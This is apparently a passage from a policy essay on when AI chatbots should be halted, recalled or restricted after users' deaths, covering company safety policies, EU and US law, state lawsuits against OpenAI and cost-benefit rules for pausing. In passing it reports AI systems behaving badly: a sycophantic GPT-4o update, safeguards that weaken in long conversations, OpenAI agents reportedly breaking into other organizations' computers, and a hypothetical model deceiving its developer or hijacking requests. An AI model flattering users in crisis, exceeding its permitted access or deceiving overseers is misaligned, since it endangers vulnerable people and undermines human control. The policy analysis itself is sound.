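The companies lost time and probably money because of the stops in late 2026, but no one lost access to a service. The stops are therefore weak evidence of what the same companies would do with a product that hundreds of millions of people use every day.

As of early December 2026, no AI company is publicly known to have withdrawn a general-purpose model because of one user's death. Character.AI came closest when it set an age limit, but it did so after several lawsuits and pressure from regulators, and adults kept their access. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, remained available in ChatGPT for most of the ten months after his death, and OpenAI cited low use when it retired the model.

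AI companies replace models so often that one could use a routine update to withdraw a version linked to a death and never give the reason. That would protect users if the new version lacked the fault. But nobody outside the company, including other businesses that might still be running the old version, would learn that it was dangerous.

The companies may have been right not to withdraw their chatbots. A full stop might have done more harm than good, particularly if the chatbot contributed little to the harm or the fault was rare. Outsiders cannot check this because neither OpenAI nor Character.AI has published an estimate of how many more users would die if it left its product unchanged.

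### What company safety policies commit to

Several AI companies have promised to stop deploying or developing models under certain conditions. They set out these conditions in frontier safety policies, which describe how a company will manage severe risks from its most advanced models. METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared 12 companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine policies had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development.

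Most of these policies set capability thresholds. The company tests what a model could help someone do, such as make a biological weapon. If the model crosses a threshold, the company must add safeguards, and if it can't make them strong enough, it must withhold the model. Under Meta's policy, for example, the company does not release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic attack. If the danger is even greater and Meta cannot reduce it, the company stops development.

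Anthropic's policy at the time dealt most directly with a model already in use. If the model needed stronger safeguards and even temporary measures were inadequate, the company would "de-deploy" it and replace it with a less capable one. The company could restore the model once the safeguards were ready, much as a grounded aircraft can return to service. The policy would be triggered by a dangerous capability rather than an injury.

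Other policies left more room for judgment. Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI gave the final decision to its chief executive or someone the chief executive chose, who could accept any remaining risk. xAI set unusually specific limits, requiring a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK.

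None of the 12 threat lists METR compiled includes suicide, psychosis or the death of a single user. The most common entries are biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that speed up AI research. Google DeepMind's policy also covers harmful manipulation, and NVIDIA's covers persuasion and manipulation. These are closer to what families allege, but DeepMind's threshold for manipulation concerns harm on a severe scale. Cohere's policy focuses more on everyday harmful outputs, such as illegal discrimination, but METR found no halting condition in it.

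OpenAI's policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One death, or several hundred, would fall far below that threshold, even if everyone agreed that ChatGPT had caused them.

Such a high threshold is defensible. The policies exist to prevent catastrophes that no company could undo, and a rule that stopped a model after every death linked to it would be unworkable for a product with a billion users. Capability tests are also poorly suited to this kind of harm, because a model can be below every threshold and still respond badly to a person in crisis. GPT-4o became more dangerous to some users when an update made it more flattering, which required no new ability to build weapons or attack computers.

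Companies do test for such responses, but under separate rules. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behavior, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that poor behavior in tests can now stop a release.

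Both commitments apply before a model reaches the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have revised their safety policies since METR's comparison, and OpenAI can now halt the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Neither company has published a comparable rule on what evidence about a user's death would lead it to restrict or withdraw a model already in use, or on who would make that decision.

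## Who can order an AI system off the market

If a company keeps a chatbot running after a user's death, only someone with legal power over the company can make it stop. The European Commission has had such power over general-purpose models since August 2026. In the US, no federal agency can recall a chatbot, so state attorneys general have gone to court.

### When EU law requires a report

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. One death is enough, and "indirectly" could include a chatbot that contributed to a suicide without being its main cause.

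Who has to report an incident depends on the product. Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These providers must test their models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

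The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, turns that phrase into specific deadlines. After learning that its model was involved, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to physical or mental health. It then sends an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, while Meta declined.

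A reasonable suspicion about the cause is enough to require a report. But the company makes that judgment itself, so one that believes its chatbot played no part in a death could decide it has nothing to report. US drug companies don't have this discretion over serious unexpected reactions.

Article 73 sets separate reporting rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. The provider has 15 days to report, or ten after a death. Until it has told the authorities, it may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could obscure the cause. That limit would be useful for chatbots, but most are not high-risk systems under the Act. The Act's high-risk duties have also been delayed to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

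### What the Commission can do

Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a general-purpose model's availability, withdraw it or recall it, where this is "necessary and appropriate". The AI Office can first evaluate the model and hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. A provider that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

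A single death would probably not be enough to justify withdrawing a model under the EU AI Act. The Act describes systemic risk in terms of a model's reach and its effects on public health or society, so the European Commission would need evidence that the same failure could recur among many users. Replaying the fatal conversation could provide some of that evidence. The provider could still object that systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, whereas much weaker chatbots also give dangerous replies to people in crisis. The Commission might answer that Article 93's clause on withdrawal does not mention systemic risk, and no court has yet settled the point.

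The Act also prohibits AI systems that exploit a person's age or disability in a way that distorts their behavior and causes significant harm. A national authority can order the withdrawal of a system that breaks this rule. But the authority would have to show exploitation, and a chatbot's failure to recognize a crisis might not alone count as that.

The new Product Liability Directive lets bereaved families seek compensation, but it does not let a court take a product off the market. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software as a product. A developer can owe compensation for a death, an injury or medically recognized psychological harm even if it was not careless. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely, which would help families with the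 problem of causation described earlier. The directive also lists a recall among the facts a court considers when judging whether a product was defective, which could make companies slower to announce one.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, stopped ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 without having the power to order an AI system off the market. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to immediately stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user types, so OpenAI blocked access from Italy.

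The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, produced false information about them and did not check users' ages. It also cited a recent data breach. None of its grounds concerned a death. The Garante had acted against the companion app Replika that February, partly because of the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people.

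In April, the Garante set terms for ChatGPT's return. By the end of the month, OpenAI had to:

- explain its use of data to users and to other people whose data it processed
- state a valid legal basis for training
- let people object to the use of their data and have false information corrected or deleted
- ask users in Italy to confirm their age

ChatGPT returned on April 28, about four weeks after the block, and OpenAI could complete other work later. It had until May 15 to begin a public information campaign and until May 31 to submit a plan for stronger age checks, which were to be running by the end of September.

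The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, kept its stop on ChatGPT short by requiring some changes before the service returned and leaving others until later. A safety regulator could do the same. But the Garante did not require OpenAI to change how the model responded to people in distress, so the case offers little guidance on when a dangerous model is safe to restore.

The block was also easy to evade. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered. Use of tools for bypassing internet blocks rose at the same time.

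The Garante would find it harder to repeat the order against OpenAI. The company has since set up its European base in Ireland, so Ireland's data protection authority is now its lead regulator. Other national authorities can act alone only in urgent cases, and for no more than three months.

### Whether a suicide is reportable in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

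- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

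One user's suicide after ordinary conversations almost certainly falls outside all four. The law does not define "loss of control", so a family could argue that it includes a chatbot that acted against its safety training. But the term more naturally describes a model that its developer can no longer direct or shut down.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's definitions but sets a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. A single suicide would almost certainly fall outside the act too.

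California's SB 243 bars operators from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referrals to crisis services, and operators must publish its details. The law defines companion chatbots as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, and it exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service. The definition probably covers ChatGPT.

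If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. These counts would help researchers estimate how many conversations involve a crisis, but operators do not have to report deaths.

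People injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for damages and a court order. They could more easily stop an operator that had no protocol than one whose protocol failed, because the law does not set a failure rate at which the chatbot must go offline.

| Rules | Is one user's suicide reportable? | Deadline | Who could stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Yes, if the provider reasonably suspects that its model contributed | 10 days, under the Code of Practice | The Commission |
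| EU rules for high-risk systems, postponed | Yes, but most chatbots fall outside | 10 days | National authorities |
| California SB 53 | Almost certainly not | 15 days for incidents that qualify | Nobody under this law |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Almost certainly not | 72 hours for incidents that qualify | Nobody under this law |
| California SB 243 | No, only crisis referrals | Yearly, from July 2027 | A court, if an injured person sues over a violation |

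### The gap in federal power

No US authority can recall companion chatbots the way the FDA can recall medical devices, according to Gaia Bernstein's policy brief for the Brookings Institution, *From Bans to Recalls* (2026). The FDA's power over software depends on the software's intended use. It can regulate a chatbot as a medical device if the company sells it to treat depression, but usually not if the company sells it for conversation, even if many users treat it as a therapist.

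The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, comes closest to having the power to order an AI system off the market. In 2023, it reached a settlement that barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The FTC could seek a similar ban on a chatbot, but it would need the company to agree or would have to win a legal case. It can use the inquiry it opened in 2025 into companion chatbots and children to gather evidence, but not to stop a product.

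### What the states are asking courts to do

Kentucky's suit against Character.AI was the first state action against an AI chatbot, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026). Florida then sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1. The Florida Attorney General's complaint combines consumer protection claims with claims of negligence, product liability and public nuisance. The state seeks damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, and permanent orders against misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and against collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent.

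The nuisance claim could lead to the broadest order. Florida wants the court to declare the marketing and sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance and to order OpenAI to end the threat. In principle, such an order could restrict sales, though in its complaint Florida does not explicitly ask for ChatGPT's complete withdrawal.

Florida's case against OpenAI spent part of the summer in federal court before a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On September 28, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Its main requests are that OpenAI keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop developing new models without independent safeguards, and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The state also objects to ChatGPT's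 use of first-person language.

The requested halt to development would leave the current ChatGPT available to adults. Much of the new evidence in the motion concerns OpenAI's agents breaking into other organizations' computers. That may justify limits on developing and testing new models, but it does not show how often ChatGPT endangers a user in crisis. The proposed ban on minors would protect users more directly, and a state court could justify it more easily than an order affecting OpenAI's development everywhere. OpenAI responded that policy should cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*.

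Florida courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the party seeking it shows that it is likely to win, that it faces irreparable harm, that it has no adequate alternative, and that the order would serve the public interest. A state must therefore prove much of its case before it gets an injunction, whereas an aviation authority can ground a fleet before investigating.

On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims about safety. The examples include encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) reports that the states want financial penalties and court-ordered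 safeguards. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) adds that they seek the deletion of user data and restrictions on testing advanced models.

In August 2026, 15 states sent OpenAI a letter asking it to stop the tests that had led to hacking until it could show that it could run them "in a controlled and responsible way" (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). The request resembles the grounding of an aircraft, because the company would have to justify a restart, but the letter had no legal force.

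Oregon sued OpenAI on November 17, seeking stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion. The state accuses the company of misleading parents about ChatGPT's safety (Duncan, 2026, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*). It also alleges that children can easily bypass the protections in the teen version of ChatGPT, and that this version did not alert parents when a child asked about suicide. Attorney General Dan Rayfield told reporters that no specific incident in Oregon had prompted the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

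Consumer protection law lets a state act without first proving what caused a particular death, a major advantage over a family's wrongful-death suit. But the natural remedy for a false safety claim is to stop making it, and OpenAI could do that without changing the chatbot. To justify a broader order, the states will need to show that ChatGPT's design is itself unlawful. Ten states are now suing OpenAI in ten courts. If the courts' orders conflict, the company may have to run different versions in different states or apply the strictest terms nationwide.

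### Bernstein's recall proposal

Bernstein wants to replace this patchwork with a system modeled on the regulation of medicines. Her proposal covers dedicated companion apps and companion features in general-purpose products such as ChatGPT. Before launch, a company would have to show that its bot stays within guardrails, does not encourage excessive use and does not displace human relationships. After launch, the company would have to report harmful effects and changes in use, such as in the number of hours people spend with the bot.

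Bernstein considers recall the most urgent part of her proposal because many of these bots are already in use. The FDA, the FTC or a new agency could order a company to remove or disable a harmful feature, often through a remote update. The product could return once its redesign met safety standards. Bernstein expects companies to start most recalls themselves, as carmakers do, because they would know the agency could force them. Common rules would also keep a company that makes its bot less addictive from losing users to competitors that do not.

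She argues that several proposed "bans" are already recalls in substance. The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would keep minors away from bots that simulate companionship, but not from customer service bots. A redesigned bot could return to the market. The comparison helps to show that a stop need not be permanent. But a recall normally follows evidence about a particular product, while an age limit would apply to every companion bot, including any that had never harmed anyone.

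The proposal also does not specify how much evidence should trigger a recall for adults. Bernstein would take bots off the market if they encourage suicide or induce psychosis, but almost any large chatbot will occasionally produce a dangerous reply. An agency would need a threshold based on how often such replies occur and how serious their consequences are.

Meyer (2026), in *It's Time to Hold AI Companies Liable*, also supports recalls and argues that a company that withdraws a faulty model should notify the people who used it, as carmakers notify car owners, and identify the messages the model wrote. Meyer, a former chief technologist at the US consumer finance regulator, points out that OpenAI announced its 2025 rollback of a sycophantic model on a company blog. Someone who had made a medical decision on that model's advice could easily have missed the announcement.

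### Speech, enforcement and cost

Companies can argue that a recall would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Bernstein replies that courts have so far declined to treat companion bots' output as protected speech, and that her proposal targets design features rather than ideas. She also cites a March 2026 verdict in which a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design. Even if some protection applied, she expects courts to use a less demanding test for rules that do not depend on the content of speech.

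Her reply is stronger for some features than for others. A regulator can limit memory or require breaks without judging what a chatbot says. Sycophancy is harder to separate from speech, because a regulator can identify flattery only by reading the replies. The Character.AI case she cites is also weak precedent, because a trial judge declined at an early stage to treat the output as speech, and the parties settled before an appeals court could rule. OpenAI is raising a First Amendment defense in a suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. An order against one feature would be easier to defend than one shutting down a service that millions of people use to find information.

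Another objection is that companies could move abroad and minors could lie about their age. Bernstein would require Apple and Google to remove noncompliant apps from their US stores, and she also suggests putting pressure on payment processors. Companies would have to verify ages and exclude minors by default, or face a recall. She does not expect perfect compliance, and a rule can protect many people without it. But app stores do not control websites or open models that people have already downloaded. Her approach would work best against large commercial services, which also have the most users.

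Critics argue that constant monitoring creates paperwork and that good data are hard to obtain. Bernstein replies that companies already collect data on use for advertising and training, and can automate much of the monitoring. That is true of data on conversations, but to count deaths, an agency would also need reports from families, doctors and coroners, and a way to match them with the company's logs without exposing private conversations. Bernstein's proposal does not include the cost of such a system.

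## Deciding whether to stop, and how much

Whoever can stop a chatbot also needs a rule for when to stop it. They could stop it after any severe harm, when the estimated rate of harm passes a limit, or when other users probably face the same fault and nobody can contain it quickly. The cases described so far show how well each rule would have worked.

### Three rules and the cases that test them

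Under a severity rule, the company stops the system after any death or grave injury that the system may have contributed to. Clinical trials often work this way. O'Brien and colleagues note that AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused COVID-19 trials after a participant fell ill, even though the illness could still have been unrelated to the trial. An independent safety board then investigates and recommends whether to restart.

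A severity rule would have grounded the 737 MAX after the Lion Air crash and prevented the 157 deaths in Ethiopia. But it would also have grounded the 787 after the Air India crash, although nobody has established a fault shared by other 787s. It would have left the MAX 9 flying with missing bolts, because the panel that blew out killed nobody. The rule is unworkable for ChatGPT unless "may have contributed" is defined strictly, because many of its users would die by suicide each week even if it had no effect on them.

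Under a rate rule, the company stops the system when the estimated rate of harm passes a limit set in advance. This works well when there is plenty of data. The rule would keep Waymo's cars on city streets, where they crash less than human drivers, and would have kept Johnson & Johnson's vaccine available to older people. The rule gives much less guidance after a first event. In December 2018, the forecast for the 737 MAX was below the FAA's draft guideline for individual risk but above its guideline for fleet risk, so whether the rule called for grounding the plane depended on which measure was used.

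The same difficulty arises with the imaginary chatbot that had one death in a billion conversations, because its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.025 to 5.6 deaths per billion. If the limit were 1 per billion, a company that used the low end would keep the chatbot running, while a regulator that used the high end would stop it. The regulator would also have to stop a chatbot with no deaths in a billion conversations, since its true rate could still be as high as 3 per billion.

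Under a mechanism rule, the company stops the system when other users probably face the same fault and no barrier can be put in place quickly. A barrier is anything that keeps the fault from causing harm, such as a return to earlier software. It must not depend on the person in danger responding correctly, which rules out the 737 MAX checklist. Under this rule, the 737 MAX would have been grounded in 2018 and the 787 would have stayed in service. After a Waymo car drove into floodwater, the company could keep the rest of its fleet running because it restricted routes the same day.

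The mechanism rule, if taken literally, would keep almost every large chatbot offline, because almost all of them have some rare fault. It should therefore apply only above a minimum failure rate. Engineers can measure a system's failure rate by replaying the conversation many times. If dangerous replies are common, and reworded versions give similar results, other people in the same situation are in danger now. If several thousand replays produce no dangerous replies, the company can reasonably investigate while the system runs.

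| Case | Severity rule | Rate rule | Mechanism rule | In hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX after its first crash | Stop | Unclear | Stop | A stop would have prevented the second crash |
| 737 MAX 9 | Keep flying | Unclear | Stop until inspected | Airlines found loose hardware on other aircraft |
| 787 | Stop | Keep flying | Keep flying | Nobody has established a shared fault |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine | Stop | Continue, at least for older people | Stop until doctors know how to treat the clots | A short pause was defensible |
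| Waymo on freeways | Keep driving | Keep driving, judging by injuries | Stop on freeways only | The incursions continued after a repair |
| ChatGPT, Tumbler Ridge | Stop | Unclear | Keep running unless replay implicates the replies | OpenAI's reporting rule was a clear failure |
| ChatGPT, Raine | Stop | Unclear | Restrict long conversations with repeated flags | Courts have not settled the cause |

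The mechanism rule, with a minimum failure rate, is the best of these rules for deciding whether to stop. A severe harm should be enough to start an investigation. The estimated rate, weighed against the benefits, is more useful for deciding how long a stop should last. Tysabri shows why both are needed. The way the drug works was reason enough to suspend it after two cases, but only a later count of cases, weighed against the relapses prevented, could justify bringing it back.

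In the Raine case, OpenAI had good reason to suspect a shared fault, because it had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations. Its systems already flagged messages about self-harm, so it could have built a barrier quickly. The mechanism rule would have required OpenAI to immediately limit long conversations with repeated flags, but not to withdraw ChatGPT.

*LLMs and mental health*, by Garcia, Chua and Brah, quotes the demand by Adam's parents that OpenAI either guarantee ChatGPT's safety or "pull GPT-4o from the market today." No company can guarantee the safety of a system that draws its replies at random, so the demand would have led to a permanent withdrawal. That doesn't make it unreasonable, but meeting it would require a different kind of product rather than a repair.

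### The case for stopping after one incident

The argument for stopping quickly starts from the fact that all copies of a model share the same weights, so a fault in one copy's weights is in every copy. The fault may still affect very few conversations.

Supporters can also argue that because the plausible death rates differ by a factor of 220, a short stop is worthwhile to guard against the highest of them. Opponents can reply that engineers can replay a model's conversations without stopping it, so a stop would prevent only the deaths that would occur during the tests. For the imaginary chatbot, two weeks of further use would lead to about 0.2 deaths at the highest plausible rate and 0.001 at the lowest. If only one death in ten becomes known, the higher figure rises to about 2. The argument is therefore sound for a stop of days or weeks while the tests run, but weak for an open-ended one.

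The third argument is that a company that expected to lose its product after a single death would have a strong reason to test it on people in crisis before release. But the threat of a stop encourages testing only if testing makes a stop less likely. If the death of anyone who had used a chatbot could trigger a stop, careful companies would have their products stopped about as often as careless ones, because the chatbot would have played no part in most of those deaths. A company would gain far more from testing if the trigger were a dangerous reply that recurred when the conversation was replayed, because the company could have found that failure itself.

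### The case against

The best reason not to stop a system on the news of a death alone is that the system may not have contributed to the death. That reason is much weaker once investigators have compared the log with what the person did and replayed the conversation, which may take only days.

Stopping a system also ends whatever good it does. Brandon Estrella, a 42-year-old marketer in Arizona, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*. Such accounts are hard to verify, but a company can't ignore them.

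The benefits of everyday use are hard to measure too. The best natural experiment is Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) tracks more than 36,000 programmers in Italy and three other countries. It finds no systematic effect on the overall output of experienced programmers, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two business days of the block, perhaps because they no longer had to correct ChatGPT's mistakes. These results replace Kreitmeir and Raschky's 2023 estimate that output briefly fell by half. *Beyond Code* (2025), by contrast, estimates an immediate 8.7% fall in productivity.

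The two estimates disagree even on whether the block did any harm. Both probably understate the effect of losing AI altogether, since Italians could still use other tools, such as GitHub Copilot, or get around the block. ChatGPT was also only a few months old, so a similar block today would affect many more people and far more of their work.

Users who lose one system may move to a worse one. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that before GPT-4o's retirement, some of its users tried to build their own versions through the API. Someone who does this can lose protections that exist only in ChatGPT, such as parental controls. This danger is mainly a reason to offer people a safer replacement when the old system stops.

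A company that expects a report to shut down its product has a reason not to report. Cruise's staff didn't tell officials that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian, even though no rule made a shutdown automatic after such a report. US drug law reduces this problem by letting a company report a reaction without accepting blame for it. A similar duty for chatbots would work better if a report led to an investigation instead of an automatic shutdown, and if hiding a death had worse consequences for the company than disclosing it. Companies would still have some reason not to report, because an investigation could end in a shutdown.

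### What a pause saves and what it costs

A simple formula brings several of these arguments together:

harm avoided = rate × exposure per week × weeks of pause × share of use not displaced

The last term is the share of conversations that simply stop, as opposed to moving to another system that is just as dangerous. The imaginary chatbot has 15,000 crisis conversations a week and one known death in 750,000 of them. Suppose the company switches it off for four weeks and half of those conversations move elsewhere:

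1/750,000 × 15,000 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.04 deaths

Given the uncertainty in the rate, the pause might prevent anywhere from 0.001 to 0.22 deaths.

A full stop would also interrupt 80 million conversations of all kinds. If half of them moved elsewhere and the rest were worth 10 cents each to users, the loss would be $4 million. That is $100 million for each death avoided at the best estimate, and $18 million at the top of the range. US transport officials value the prevention of one death at a little over $13 million when they assess safety rules, so a full stop would fail their test. The 10 cents is an assumption, though, and at 5 cents the stop would pass at the top of the range.

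Restricting only the crisis conversations looks far better. If a filter caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the others, it would restrict about 128,000 conversations over four weeks, most of them by mistake. This would avoid about 0.03 deaths and cost users roughly $6,400, or $200,000 per death avoided. Even if the restricted conversations were worth 50 times as much as assumed, the cost would still be below $13 million per death avoided at the best estimate.

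However, this leaves out any lives the chatbot saves. If it prevents one suicide in every 750,000 crisis conversations, cutting those conversations off would cause as many deaths as it prevented. The length of the pause would not change that balance, because both numbers would grow with it. Nobody has measured how many suicides chatbots prevent, so a company can't assume that the safest response to a person in crisis is to end the conversation.

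Moving the conversation to a safer model avoids much of this problem. With a replacement, the last term of the formula becomes 1 − *d* × *k*, where *d* is the share of use that moves to another system and *k* is that system's danger relative to the original. If half of the use moves to a system twice as dangerous, the term is zero and the pause does not reduce total harm. If all of it moves to a system half as dangerous, the term is 0.5, so the company avoids as much harm as with the full stop above and nobody loses the service.

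A reduction of that size is plausible. Garcia and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in conversations about self-harm and suicide. If deaths fell in the same proportion, moving everyone from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would prevent about half the deaths GPT-4o would otherwise cause. That is a large assumption, because the remaining undesired responses could be the most dangerous ones.

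### Stopping part of a system

O'Brien and colleagues had partial stops in mind when they wrote their 2023 framework. They sort the options into five groups, which a company can combine:

| Type of limit | Examples from O'Brien and colleagues | Value after a severe harm to a user |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Blocking some users, or allowing only approved ones | Can exclude minors, if the company can identify them |
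| By frequency | Caps on prompts, users or connected applications | Low against a single dangerous reply, but a cap on users limits exposure |
| By feature | Output filters, session resets, a shorter context window | High if the fault depends on long conversations or on a feature such as memory |
| By use | Bans on high-stakes uses, or a narrower version of the model | Useful for a business product, but hard to enforce in private chats |
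| Shutdown | Removing the model, cutting its power, or barring its return until an independent review | Covers everyone, including those whom the fault would never affect |

The framework was designed for catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, so some of its measures are better suited than others to responding to a user's death. Session resets, which end a conversation after a set number of messages, are especially relevant to the weakness that OpenAI acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit. In February 2023, Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five questions per session because long sessions had produced strange and hostile replies. Shortening the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, has a similar effect to resetting sessions.

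Later lists are more specific about security and business customers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds freezing fine-tuning (the extra training through which customers adapt a model) and returning to a saved version known to be safe. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a series of documented steps: slowing access, suspending one customer, retiring a version with notice, and ending the whole service. Suspending one customer would help if a single companion app had removed safeguards that other apps kept.

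The most useful addition for people in crisis is OpenAI's redirection of some sensitive conversations to another model, regardless of which model the user chose. This keeps the conversation going and replaces only the part of the system that might be dangerous. It works only if the system recognizes the crisis, but the same is true of any restriction aimed at these users.

A company should choose the smallest stop that reliably covers everyone exposed to the fault. It can redirect dangerous conversations if it can identify them. Otherwise, it can roll back to an earlier version that lacks the fault. It has to test that version first, since the one OpenAI restored in April 2025 was still sycophantic, according to The Decoder. If no version is safe, the company can close the service to the people most at risk. A full shutdown is right when the company cannot tell who is in danger and the failure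 is common.

The company can act faster if it makes some of these choices in advance. O'Brien and colleagues recommend setting the thresholds for each measure before release and naming who may act on them. In one of their invented scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests overnight. The head of the security team shuts it down without waking the chief executive, because the response plan allows it. They also cite Toyota, where any worker on the production line can halt it. A team that reviews flagged conversations could similarly be allowed to shut off a single feature, and senior managers could decide later whether to restore it.

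### Businesses that depend on the model

A sudden shutdown could damage other companies' products, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers and customers agree on a fallback in advance, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. Contracts should allow the developer to restrict the model in an emergency and should settle who gets a refund. Otherwise, a developer that has promised uninterrupted service could be under pressure to restore a dangerous model.

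They also suggest letting approved safety-critical customers keep access when others lose it. This makes sense for an electricity company that uses the model to read maintenance logs. But they also count makers of mental health apps as safety-critical customers. If the fault is a dangerous response to people in crisis, those apps would have the strongest claim to an exemption even though their users would be the most vulnerable. An exemption should therefore depend on both how badly the customer needs the model and whether the fault could reach the customer's users.

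OpenAI promises API customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires it to act sooner. That exception is essential, because six months is far too long to leave a dangerous model running. But customers would learn more if OpenAI always said when it was using the exception. On October 14, 2026, the company announced that the remaining general-purpose versions of GPT-4o would leave the API on January 14, 2027. OpenAI's list of retirements does not explain why it gave only three months' notice, and a developer on its community forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice". Without an explanation, customers can't tell whether they should also worry about what the model has already told their users.

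In ChatGPT, too, businesses, schools and universities can turn on selected older models for a limited period while they adapt, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. GPT-4o is no longer among them. The extra time is sensible for an ordinary upgrade, but after a withdrawal for safety it could leave students using the faulty model after everyone else had lost access.

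### Models that nobody can recall

None of these measures works reliably once a developer has published a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because restrictions on them are "largely unenforceable". The developer can remove the files from its own site, ask other sites to do the same, warn users and release a corrected version. But anyone who has already downloaded the model can keep running it and can remove its safeguards.

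A car recall also depends on owners, many of whom never bring the car in, but the carmaker can usually find out who they are and write to them. A developer generally doesn't know who is running its weights or which apps contain them. Regulators could still act against a large company that offers the model to the public, which would protect many of its users, but a person running a copy at home would be out of reach.

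The main opportunity to stop an open model is before its release. Because a developer can't correct a mistake after publishing a model's weights, it should require stronger evidence of safety than one that keeps the weights on its own servers. Publishing the weights of an older model raises the same problem. In October 2026, a GPT-4o supporter proposed that OpenAI release the retired model's weights but not its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The supporter pointed out that OpenAI would no longer have to run the model for its admirers. But OpenAI would also lose any ability to restrict the model, even if courts later found that it had contributed to several deaths.

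### What the withdrawal of GPT-4o cost its users

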